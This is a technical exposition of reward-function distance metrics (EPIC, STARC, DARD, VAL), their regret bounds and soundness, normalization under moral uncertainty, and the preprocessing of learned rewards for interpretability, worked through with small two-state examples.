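The zero reward has no direction, so no positive factor can give it length one. Skalse and colleagues leave it at the origin. With L2 norms, its distance from every scaled reward is 1, compared with 1.41 between unrelated rewards and 2 between opposite ones. If distance is measured as an angle, they suggest setting it to 90° between the zero reward and any other, which treats the zero reward as unrelated to everything. A Pearson correlation with a constant reward is undefined, so EPIC needs a special rule for this case.

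No symmetric distance fits the zero reward perfectly. Training on any other reward does no harm if the true reward is zero, but an agent trained on the zero reward when the true reward is nonzero may do anything, including the worst. NPEC isn't symmetric, so it can reflect this difference. Gleave and colleagues define it as 0 when the second reward is equivalent to zero, and it equals 1 when only the first is.

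Rewards that are nearly zero cause more trouble in practice, because scaling them up also enlarges their errors. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the learned reward is wrong by 0.02 on the transition from B to A. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is 0.008. If the true reward is (0, 0.01, 0, 0) and the error is the same, the distance is 0.31. The larger distance correctly reflects a change in ordering, since the learned reward is now higher for going back than for going out. But in absolute terms, an agent would lose very little by following the learned reward.

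In the extreme case, when the true reward gives every policy the same value and the learned one contains only noise, scaling turns the noise into a reward with norm 1. Recording the norm before dividing by it makes such cases easy to spot.

### What disappears with the scale

Dividing a reward by its norm erases how strongly it favours one policy over another. This doesn't matter if the agent maximizes that reward alone, but it does if another term is added to the reward. Suppose every move in the two-state world carries a penalty of p, and the reward for going from A to B is λ. The best policy is to switch at every step if p is below λ/3, to go to B and stay there if p is between λ/3 and λ, and never to move if p is above λ.

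Scaling (0, 1, 0, 0) by the L1 norm of its canonical form leaves λ at 1, while scaling by the L2 norm raises it to 1.79. With a penalty of 0.5 per move, "go to B and stay" is optimal under the L1 norm, and switching is optimal under the L2 norm. The choice of norm therefore determines behaviour here, though it had no effect before. Anyone who plans to combine rewards has to justify the scale, but a reward that will only be displayed can keep its original one.

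The same difficulty arises in ethics when an agent is unsure which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers giving each theory a reward function and adding them up, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. If one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where a theory dominates the agent's behaviour even though the agent has little confidence in it. For example, a theory with a credence of 1% and 1,000 units at stake contributes 10 to the credence-weighted sum, while a theory with a credence of 99% and one unit at stake contributes 0.99. The paper proposes changing how the agent combines the theories, either by discarding the most extreme values before averaging or by choosing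 the option with the highest median.

Another remedy is to rescale the theories first. The two usual ways of comparing utilities between people or theories closely resemble the norms above. Range normalization gives every utility function the same gap between its best and worst options, as dividing a reward by its return range does when the options are policies. Variance normalization gives every utility function the same variance across options, as EPIC's correlation does when the options are transitions.

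The two methods can favour different theories. Suppose there are ten options. One theory assigns 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest, and another assigns 1 to five options and 0 to the other five. Both have a range of 1, so range normalization gives them equal weight. Their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so variance normalization widens the first theory's gap to 3.33 and the second's to 2, which gives the first theory more weight because it has a single top option.

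Each method also has a weakness. If we add an eleventh option that the second theory rates at −9, that theory's range grows tenfold, and range normalization shrinks its other preferences to a tenth of their size. Variance normalization shrinks them only by a factor of about 5.5. But listing the same option several times changes the variance and not the range. For rewards, the equivalent is EPIC's dependence on the coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts.

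Both methods assume that every theory has equally much at stake, so a theory that rates the options almost equally gets as much influence as one that rates an option as catastrophic. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* questions whether theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than outcomes, have any common scale. It therefore adds up only comparable theories, and treats the combined theory and the remaining ones as incomparable with each other.

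## Which canonical forms bound the loss from using the wrong reward

In PointMaze, the learned rewards with a small EPIC distance from the true reward produced good agents, but a guarantee requires a proof that a small distance always implies a small loss from training on the wrong reward. Let R_A be the true reward, R_B the learned one, and π_A and π_B their optimal policies. The loss, called regret, is J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B), where J_A is a policy's score under the true reward.

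### EPIC's bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that in a finite environment

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution D. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition with more than K times its probability under D, so poor coverage increases K and loosens the bound. If a policy makes a transition half the time at some step, and D gives that transition a probability of 0.01, K must be at least 50. If D omits the transition, no K is large enough and there is no bound. The Mirage reward could therefore look perfect under expert coverage and still produce a bad agent.

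The factor of 16 comes from four steps:

1. Suppose two rewards differ by δ on average over D. On the transitions a policy makes at any one step, they differ by at most Kδ on average. Summing over all steps with discounting, the policy's scores under the two rewards differ by at most Kδ/(1 − γ).
2. Switching from π_A to π_B cannot lower the score under R_B. It can therefore lower the score under R_A by at most twice that difference, 2Kδ/(1 − γ).
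3. Apply this to the canonical rewards after scaling them to length one. Their average difference δ is at most their L2 distance, which is twice the EPIC distance. The limit is now 4K·D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
4. To return to the original units, multiply by the length of the canonical form of R_A, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

The bound is usually far too loose to give a useful numerical limit on regret. For the two-state rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), with uniform distributions and an equal chance of starting in A or B, K is 2, ‖R_A‖₂ is 0.5 and the EPIC distance is 0.45. This gives a bound of 14.3, but the best policy scores only 1 more than the worst, so regret cannot exceed 1. The EPIC distance would have to be below 0.03 for the bound to be less than 1. The actual regret is 0, because both rewards have the same optimal policy.

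The bound gets looser for larger problems. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as |S|²|A|, which is 100,000 for 100 states and ten actions. If γ = 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 200, but with that K the bound falls below 200 only when the EPIC distance is below about one millionth. The theorem still establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments, provided the coverage is adequate there.

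Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving unlikely and impossible transitions out of D, which makes K smaller. But the previous section showed that the limit in step 4 can fail when D contains only real transitions, and the stated bound can then fail too. This happens in the locked-door world, where both actions in B lead back to B, if the true reward is (0, 0.01, −8, 0) and the learned one is (0, −0.01, −8, 0). With uniform D_S and equal coverage of the three possible moves, the EPIC distance is 0.0014, K is 3 and ‖R_A‖₂ is 0.0058, so the bound is 0.0008. The true reward's optimal policy goes from A to B and scores 0.005, while the learned reward's optimal policy stays in A and scores 0. The regret is therefore 0.005, about six times the bound.

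Stopping the proof after step 3 avoids this. If σ is the standard deviation of the canonical form of R_A over D, the regret is at most 4Kσ·D_EPIC/(1 − γ) for any coverage distribution. This bound is 0.057 in the locked-door case and 2.0 for the first pair, down from 14.3.

In a continuous environment, a policy may visit only a set of transitions that has probability zero under D, such as a single path. The reward on that path could then be anything without affecting the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rewards of two transitions differ by at most L per unit of distance between them. Their regret bound then gains a term that is proportional to L and grows with how far probability must be moved from D to match the transitions of the optimal policies. This term doesn't shrink with the EPIC distance, but a separate theorem shows that regret still goes to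 zero as the EPIC distance does if D has some minimum density everywhere and the policies spread their visits smoothly.

### Regret as a share of what is at stake

A loss of 1 is minor if the best policy scores 1,000 more than the worst, but it is the largest possible loss if the difference is only 1. Skalse and colleagues therefore measure the loss relative to the return range, max J₁ − min J₁. They also consider every pair of policies, because training can move an agent from any policy to any other that scores at least as high under the learned reward.

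They call a reward distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

They call it complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance d between two rewards to be zero when all policies have the same return under each of them. The constants L and U may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. If W is the largest possible loss as a share of the return range, soundness and completeness together mean that L·d ≤ W ≤ U·d. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives.

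Because W considers all pairs of policies, it can be large even when two rewards share an optimal policy. For the rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which do share one, W is 0.75. A policy that always leaves A and returns from B with probability 0.4 scores 0.75 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. "Go to A and stay" scores 0 under the first reward but also 0.5 under the second, so training on the second reward could end with either policy.

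In a small environment with known dynamics, one can compute W directly. A policy's score is linear in its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy makes each transition, so finding the worst pair of policies is a linear program. A distance is more useful when that program is too large to solve, or in a proof, where a formula is easier to handle than a search over policies.

### STARC metrics

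STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". A STARC metric has three parts:

- a canonicalization c, which is linear and removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution
- a norm n on the canonical rewards
- a metric m that agrees with some norm up to constant factors, such as the L2 distance or the angle between two rewards

The standardized reward s(R) is c(R)/n(c(R)), or zero if c(R) is zero, and the distance is

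d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

VAL, which subtracts a fixed policy's value function, and the full minimal canonicalization can both serve as the canonicalization function c in a STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete.

The proof that STARC metrics are sound follows the proof for EPIC until the last step. If two standardized rewards are close, every policy has similar scores under both, so a policy that scores higher than another under one reward cannot score much lower than it under the other reward. Undoing the scaling then multiplies the loss by n(c(R₁)). The EPIC proof bounds this factor by the size of the original reward. For a STARC metric, the return range is a norm on the canonical rewards, and in a finite environment any two norms are within constant factors of each other. So n(c(R₁)) is at most a constant times the return range, as soundness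 requires.

To prove completeness, one has to find two policies whose scores show the difference between the rewards. If the standardized rewards are a distance d apart, the angle between them is at least a constant times d. Projecting them onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ may shrink this angle, but only by a limited factor, because no nonzero canonical reward projects to zero. The occupancy measures of all policies contain a small ball. Among pairs of opposite points on its surface that have the same score under R₂, one can choose the pair that differs most under R₁. The scores of these two points under R₁ differ by the ball's diameter, times the length of the projected R₁, times the sine of the angle between the projected rewards. If that angle exceeds 90°, moving directly against R₁ raises the score under R₂, and the loss is larger still. The length of the projected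 R₁ is at least a constant times the return range, so the loss is at least a constant times d times the return range.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics.

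How much this means depends on the constants. They are small in the two-state world, since with L2 norms the VAL distance for the uniformly random policy is always between half and twice that for "never move". But if an agent has one chance in a million of ever reaching some state, and two rewards disagree only there, an unweighted norm can put the rewards far apart even though using the wrong one barely lowers the average return, so L has to be tiny. Two STARC metrics can then give very different distances, and the theorem gives no reason to trust one over the other.

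### Opposite tasks with almost no EPIC distance

The locked-door rewards (0, 0.01, −8, 0) and (0, −0.01, −8, 0) also show why EPIC is not sound. In that world, an agent in A should leave under the first reward and stay under the second, so training on the wrong one loses the entire return range. With uniform D_S and uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is 0.001, because both canonical rewards come almost entirely from the shared −8. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the distance as close to zero as we like while W stays at 1, so no constant U satisfies the bound.

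EPIC's own bound holds here. With uniform coverage, ‖R_A‖₂ and K are both 4, and the bound is 0.51. The regret is 0.005, about a hundredth of the bound, but that is also the most an agent could lose. The bound is uninformative because the reward is large and the range of returns is tiny. VAL discards the −8 and gives the two rewards a distance of 2, the maximum for L2 norms.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result with the same construction. They take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add the same large S'-redistribution to each. This works even without an impossible transition. If an action leads to A or B with equal chance, adding 8 to the reward for landing in A and subtracting 8 from the reward for landing in B leaves every policy's score unchanged but makes the reward much larger in magnitude.

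Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD, which averages only over likely next states, limits regret. The locked-door pair shows that DARD is not sound in that world. With equal coverage of the three possible moves, the pair's DARD distance is 0.002, and it shrinks towards zero as we replace 0.01 with smaller numbers. The three-state cycle already showed that DARD isn't always complete. A weaker bound, relative to the size of the reward, remains possible. In a finite environment with full coverage, this bound would hold if any two rewards with the same DARD output, up to a constant, differed only by shaping. Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether DARD's output identifies a reward up to shaping.

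### A large EPIC distance without any disagreement

EPIC can also fail by assigning a positive distance to two rewards that order all policies identically in every possible environment. Skalse and colleagues construct such a pair.

A two-state version rewards only the action "go to A" in state A. Any environment is allowed, so this action might lead to either state. R₁ gives 1 for landing in A and 0.01 for landing in B, and R₂ swaps these values. If the action leads to A with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.01(1 − p) under R₁ and 0.01p + (1 − p) under R₂, both of which are positive for every p. A policy's score under either reward is therefore a positive number times the discounted number of times it takes this action in A, so the two rewards order policies the same way in every environment. Yet with uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.80, more than the 0.71 between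 unrelated rewards.

This is compatible with the theorem that shaping is the only addition that is safe in every environment. That theorem concerns terms that one can add to any reward, while R₁ and R₂ agree only because nothing else has a reward. If "go to B" in state A also had a reward of 0.5, then in the ordinary two-state world, where actions always work, R₁ would make it best to stay in A and R₂ would make it best to leave. The construction disproves completeness, but a large distance between R₁ and R₂ is sensible if one cares about small changes to the task.

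### When the environment is unknown

Gleave and colleagues did not aim for completeness, pointing out that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, and the reward ignores the action, then all policies score the same and regret is always zero, however different the rewards are. STARC metrics can be complete only because they depend on one particular environment.

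EPIC is also independent of the environment's dynamics by design, which matters if someone unlocks the door in the locked-door world. The agent can then incur the −8 penalty, and avoiding it accounts for most of the range of returns under both rewards. The regret is still 0.005, but this is small relative to a return range of about 8, so an EPIC distance of 0.001 describes the difference between the rewards fairly. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing a STARC metric with the dynamics of the deployment environment, but this requires being able to sample from that environment.

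For unknown environments, their appendix describes a family of "EPIC-like" metrics. These have the same three parts as STARC metrics, but the canonicalization removes only potential shaping and doesn't depend on the environment. EPIC belongs to the family when its distributions cover all states and actions. So does the minimal canonicalization for shaping alone, and so does shaping by a value function from one fixed, imaginary environment. Every such metric satisfies

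J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖₂ · d(R₁, R₂)

for all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). A single U works for every transition function and starting distribution. This extends the bound of Gleave and colleagues from optimal policies to all policies. No EPIC-like metric is sound or complete, since the two constructions above work against all of them.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested whether the theoretical differences matter in practice, using 192 random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Each action led mainly to about five states. Rewards were random tables of numbers, some with scaling, constants or shaping added. Two independent random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so to get a wide spread of distances, the researchers drew 16 pairs per environment, moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 equal steps, and compared the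 starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

For each pair of rewards, they found the optimal policy for each and measured how much return was lost under each reward by following the other's optimal policy, as a share of that reward's return range. Regret was the average of the two losses. They then correlated regret with distances built from six ways of canonicalizing (including none), six norms for scaling or no scaling, and six norms for measuring the distance. There were 223 measures in total, including regret. The table leaves out the unscaled versions.

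| Canonicalization | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | Best combination of norms | Worst combination of norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Minimal, shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

(For the shaping-only minimal rule, the researchers scaled only by the L1 and L2 norms.)

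VAL is the only rule in the table that gives a STARC metric, and it did best with L2 norms. VAL accounts for 73% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC, and it beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

The test favours VAL in that most transitions in these environments almost never happen, and VAL's averaging gives their rewards almost no weight. With L2 norms, weighting by transition probability closes more than half of EPIC's gap to VAL. In an environment where rewards hardly depend on the next state, EPIC would probably lose less.

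The experiment doesn't test the theorems directly, either. It measured regret only between optimal policies, so the pair (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) would count as having no regret even though W is 0.75. A sound and complete distance also did not always predict regret better. VAL with L∞ scaling and an L1 distance had a correlation of 0.708, below the original EPIC's 0.778. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee agreement only up to constant factors.

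The environments were also small enough to compute every distance exactly. The theorems cover finite environments, and their guarantees apply to the true distance. They are little help when the estimated distance is far off, as it was in Reacher and in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Using the guarantees in theory

A distance with a formula and a guarantee lets theorists say how wrong a learned reward can be. Skalse and Abate did this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it has to assume how behaviour depends on the reward. Three assumptions are common:

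- the person acts optimally
- the person is "Boltzmann-rational", choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions
- the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness

Real people fit none of these exactly. Earlier researchers either checked only whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, which treats small and large errors alike, or measured the error by the plain L2 distance. Skalse and Abate use the STARC metric based on the smallest equivalent reward, halved so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

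Let f be the assumed model of behaviour and g the real one, each a function from rewards to policies. The core of their definition is that f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

In other words, R₁ and R₂ must be close whenever R₁ explains the behaviour that R₂ produced. The definition also requires that the error stay below ε when the model is right, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximizes reward plus randomness, and the model is exactly right, the inferred reward orders policies correctly and its distance from the true reward is zero. But they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

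In the two-state world, for example, suppose a person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and has the reward (0, 0.01, 0, 0). The person goes from A to B 50.17% of the time and from B to A 50.08% of the time. Under the opposite reward, (0, −0.01, 0, 0), these figures would be 49.75% and 50%. A habit that shifts these choices by less than half a percentage point is therefore enough to make the algorithm infer the opposite reward, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward.

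This is the earlier problem with near-zero rewards, since following the wrong reward would lower the score by at most 0.01. The definition of ε-robustness can be restricted to a chosen set of rewards, and a set without near-zero rewards would exclude this case. A person with strong preferences would have to deviate much further from the model for the same reversal to occur.

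## Picking the equivalent reward that is easiest to read

Measuring a reward distance requires a reference reward, and engineers usually learn a reward because they don't have one. The alternative is for a person to inspect the learned reward, but the canonical forms described so far are hard to read. For example, the smallest equivalent of (0, 1, 0, 0) by L2 norm is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), and few readers would guess from it that the original reward was a single bonus for going from A to B.

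*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined raw learned rewards with general-purpose tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect the output. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) proposed simplifying the reward first. Their method searches among all rewards equal up to potential shaping for the one that minimizes a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. The user then plots that reward instead of the original.

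### How the search works

The method learns a potential Φ, stored as one number per state or as a small neural network:

1. Sample transitions from a distribution D and evaluate the reward r on them.
2. Add the shaping term for Φ to get the shaped reward r'.
3. Compute the cost of r'.
4. Adjust Φ by gradient descent to lower the cost, and repeat.

The method changes only Φ, so the cost function has to be differentiable but r does not. r can be a black box produced by any learning algorithm.

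Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost function. The first encourages sparse rewards, which are easy to read because most entries are zero. It uses the mean of |r'| (the L1 cost) or the mean of log(1 + |r'|) instead of the number of non-zero entries, because a count has no useful gradient and a noisy learned reward is rarely equivalent to one with exact zeros. The second kind encourages smooth rewards, whose trend a reader can follow over time. It applies the same two functions to the difference between the rewards of successive steps.

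Jenner and Gleave offer several cost functions because each describes a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for readability. For example, a reward with one value in half of the world and another value in the other half is easy to understand but not sparse. They suggest finding the best reward under each cost function and letting the user choose among them.

They leave the scale alone because their plots can be drawn for rewards of any size. Rescaling would also let the search bring every cost close to zero just by shrinking the reward.

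### What the costs select in the two-state world

The table shows the costs of six equivalent rewards. The first two columns of numbers are sums over the four transitions, and the last is a sum of absolute differences over the eight possible pairs of successive transitions. With uniform weights, ranking the rewards by sum or by mean gives the same order.

| Reward | Sum of \|r\| | Sum of log(1 + \|r\|) | Smoothness |
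| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Shaped (0, 2, −2, −1) | 5 | 2.89 | 16 |
| EPIC, uniform D_S (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 1 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| Orthogonal projection (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | 1 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| VAL, "always go to B" (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 3 |
| VAL, "switch every step" (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3) | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |

The shaped reward has a higher L1 cost than the other five, which all tie. Shaping never changes AB + BA − AA − BB, which is 1 for this reward, so the absolute values of the four entries must sum to at least 1. Every equivalent reward with no negative entry for moving and no positive entry for staying reaches this minimum. For instance, raising the potential of A by 0.1 lowers AB from 1 to 0.9 and changes AA from 0 to −0.05 and BA from 0 to 0.05. The absolute values still sum to 1, but the reward now has three non-zero entries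 instead of one.

Minimizing L1 is not a canonicalization, because the original reward and EPIC's form are equivalent and both are already at the minimum, so gradient descent cannot improve on either.

This tie depends on the world being so small. If we added a third state, with zero-reward transitions to and from both of the others, the original would be the only reward with the smallest total, because any shaping would also put non-zero rewards on the new transitions.

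The logarithmic cost breaks the tie. Expanding the product of the terms 1 + |r| shows that it is at least 1 plus the sum of the |r|, and therefore at least 2. The sum of the logarithms is then at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, and only a reward with a single non-zero entry can reach that value. In this class, the only such reward is the original.

The lowest-cost reward is hard to find because the logarithmic cost has several local minima. Both VAL rewards in the table are among them, since every small change to the potential raises their cost. Gradient descent that starts near either one will stop there.

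The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the units of the reward. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, give an example from signal processing in which three unknowns have to satisfy two equations, 2x + y + z = 1 and x + y + 2z = 1. The sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0), but (1/3, 0, 1/3) has the smaller L1 total. It also has the smaller total if we sum log(1 + |v|) over the three unknowns v, at 0.58 against 0.69 for the sparse solution. If we multiply both solutions by 10, the sparse solution has the smaller logarithmic total, at 2.40 against 2.93.

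Candès and colleagues replace the 1 in this formula with an adjustable number ε, and recommend setting it slightly below the expected size of the non-zero entries. A smaller ε brings the formula closer to counting the non-zero entries but makes bad local minima more likely. Jenner and Gleave fix ε at 1, so for rewards much smaller than 1 their formula behaves almost like L1.

The smoothness cost selects a different reward, (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3), but not uniquely. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all differences unchanged, so the equivalent reward (0, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3) is just as smooth. The first version has zeros exactly where the best policy moves and penalties elsewhere, so a reader can see what the agent should do, but not that the original reward was a single bonus. The sparse version shows the bonus, but the reader has to work out the behaviour.

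### Rewards hidden by shaping

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10×10 grids, where they could plot the reward of every transition. In Goal, the reward is 1 on one corner square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with three potentials: the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, the negative of that number, and random values. The disguised rewards are hard to read, especially the random one. Preprocessing turned all three into something close to the original, and left the undisguised reward largely unchanged.

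The second reward, Path, favours a diagonal route to the goal. It is not sparse, so its L1 cost is fairly high, but the shaped versions have even higher L1 costs. Preprocessing again recovered a similar pattern. The L1 and logarithmic versions performed almost equally well, which suggests that ties like those in the two-state world matter less on a grid, where each state has more neighbours.

They also used mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its states are continuous, so they plotted the reward over time during expert trajectories. For two simple shapings, the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. For a more complex shaping, the result was much simpler than the input but not fully clean.

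That constant can mislead a reader if episodes end. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential of a terminal state has to be zero, and that adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy. Suppose a task has a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal, with γ = 0.99. Adding 1 to every reward would make them all 0, so the agent would have no reason to finish. Correct shaping gives 0 for every earlier step and 99 for reaching the goal, so a plot that omits the last step would show only zeros.

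### Is the leftover noise real error?

These disguised rewards were all exactly equivalent to a simple one, but a learned reward may not be. On the same grids, Jenner and Gleave learned rewards from synthetic preference comparisons and, using AIRL, from expert demonstrations. After preprocessing, the preference-based rewards still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to spot. The AIRL rewards differed more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

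In mountain car, they learned one reward from preferences based on the true reward and another from preferences based on a shaped version of it. The second set of preferences simulates those of people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both rewards simpler, especially the second, but both remained noisy. Optimizing for sparsity worked better than optimizing for smoothness.

Jenner and Gleave infer that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned reward, because the same procedure gave clean results on a shaped version of the true reward.

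The inference is fairly strong for the grids. A 10×10 grid has 460 possible transitions but only 100 potentials, so shaping cannot remove most patterns of noise. The search could still have failed, however. Solving the linear equations for the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm would find the best potential for that norm without the risk of a local minimum, and would show how much of the noise can be removed by shaping.

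It is weaker for mountain car, where they computed the cost on the same kind of transitions that they plotted. Along a trajectory that never repeats a state, some potential can make every reward zero. Start from Φ = 0 at the final state and work backwards, setting

Φ(s_t) = r_t + γΦ(s_(t+1))

The shaped reward r_t + γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) is then zero at every step, whatever r was. So shaping could have removed all the noise in the plots. The noise remained either because the small network could not represent such an irregular potential or because the search did not find one.

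A perfectly flat plot would not have been good news either, because opposite rewards can both produce one. In the two-state world, an expert who switches at every step makes only the transitions AB and BA. If D contains only these, the search can turn (0, 1, 0, 0) into (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3) and the opposite reward, (0, −1, 0, 0), into (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3). Both results are zero on AB and BA, so both would appear as a line at zero. Sampling D more widely than the expert's path would prevent this.

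Other evidence does support the view that learned rewards contain real errors. In PointMaze, the AIRL rewards were far from the true reward even after EPIC had removed shaping. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new agents from scratch on rewards learned from preferences. One world had two rooms, and the agent was supposed to stay in the inner one. The learned reward sometimes had spurious peaks in the outer room, which the training data rarely covered. Some new agents pursued these peaks and received almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this world.

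In the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on the learned reward did worse the better the original agent had become during reward learning. They suspect that the preference data ended up containing almost only good behaviour, which made the reward unreliable for agents early in training. A plot of the reward along expert trajectories would miss such errors, however well preprocessing worked.

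### Equivalent rewards can train differently

A reader may approve a simplified reward and then train an agent on the original. In theory both rewards have the same optimal policies, but a learning algorithm may reach a good policy under one and not the other. Jenner and Gleave list this as a limitation and say it is most serious where training is difficult.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows exactly what shaping does to Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s,a), and after each step moves the entry towards r + γ max Q(s',a'). Compare two learners. The first gets shaped rewards and starts from the table Q₀. The second gets unshaped rewards and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). The first learner's error on its first step is

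r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s',a') − Q₀(s,a)

The second learner's error is the same because the potentials are already in its table, so both tables change by the same amount. By induction, this continues as long as the learners have the same experiences. Their estimates in any state differ by Φ(s) for every action, which does not affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates.

Shaping thus works like a different starting guess, which can determine whether an agent ever finds the reward. For example, a learner in A might start with all estimates at zero, always pick the action with the highest estimate, and stay put when there is a tie. Under (0, 1, 0, 0), the easier reward to read, staying earns 0, so the estimates never change and the learner never leaves its starting state. Under the equivalent reward (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3), staying in either state lowers the estimate for staying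 below zero, so the learner soon switches at every step, which is optimal.

The gap can be wide in larger problems. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need exponential time to find a goal, while optimistic estimates guarantee polynomial time in deterministic environments. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25×25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, though their performance took a long time to settle. Those that started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Changing all the initial estimates by a constant is the same as adding a constant to the potential, except at the terminal state.

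When estimates are stored in a table, the usual exploration rules are enough for shaping to have the same effect as initialization, although *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the required conditions are unrealistically strict. A neural network is different, because its initial outputs can't be set as precisely and each update also changes its estimates for other states. Shaping still affects learning, but the effect is harder to predict. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that some choices of shaping reduce the number of samples an agent needs.

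Searching among equivalent rewards can also serve purposes other than readability. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) chooses the shaping potential to make planning easier, and *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that solve a task by moving from one equivalent reward to another. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that simpler rewards are easier to understand but may lack the detailed feedback that makes learning efficient.

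The shaping class can also be too small. If the environment is fixed, a search that allows S'-redistribution as well could remove more clutter, such as the −8 on the impossible transition in the locked-door world.

### Does it help people?

No one seems to have tested preprocessing with human readers. The claim that the processed rewards are easier to understand rests on Jenner and Gleave's own reading of their plots.

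The closest evidence suggests that a readable reward may not be enough. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Each reward was a simple combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Participants also saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. When each reward was shown only as a function, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, computed from the expert's ranking, this rose to 93%.

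These rewards were already about as simple as rewards get. The hard part was working out what an agent would do with them, and one participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Preprocessing might have helped with some pairs, since the researchers deliberately chose rewards that differed in magnitude or range, but readers would still have had to work out the agent's behavior themselves.

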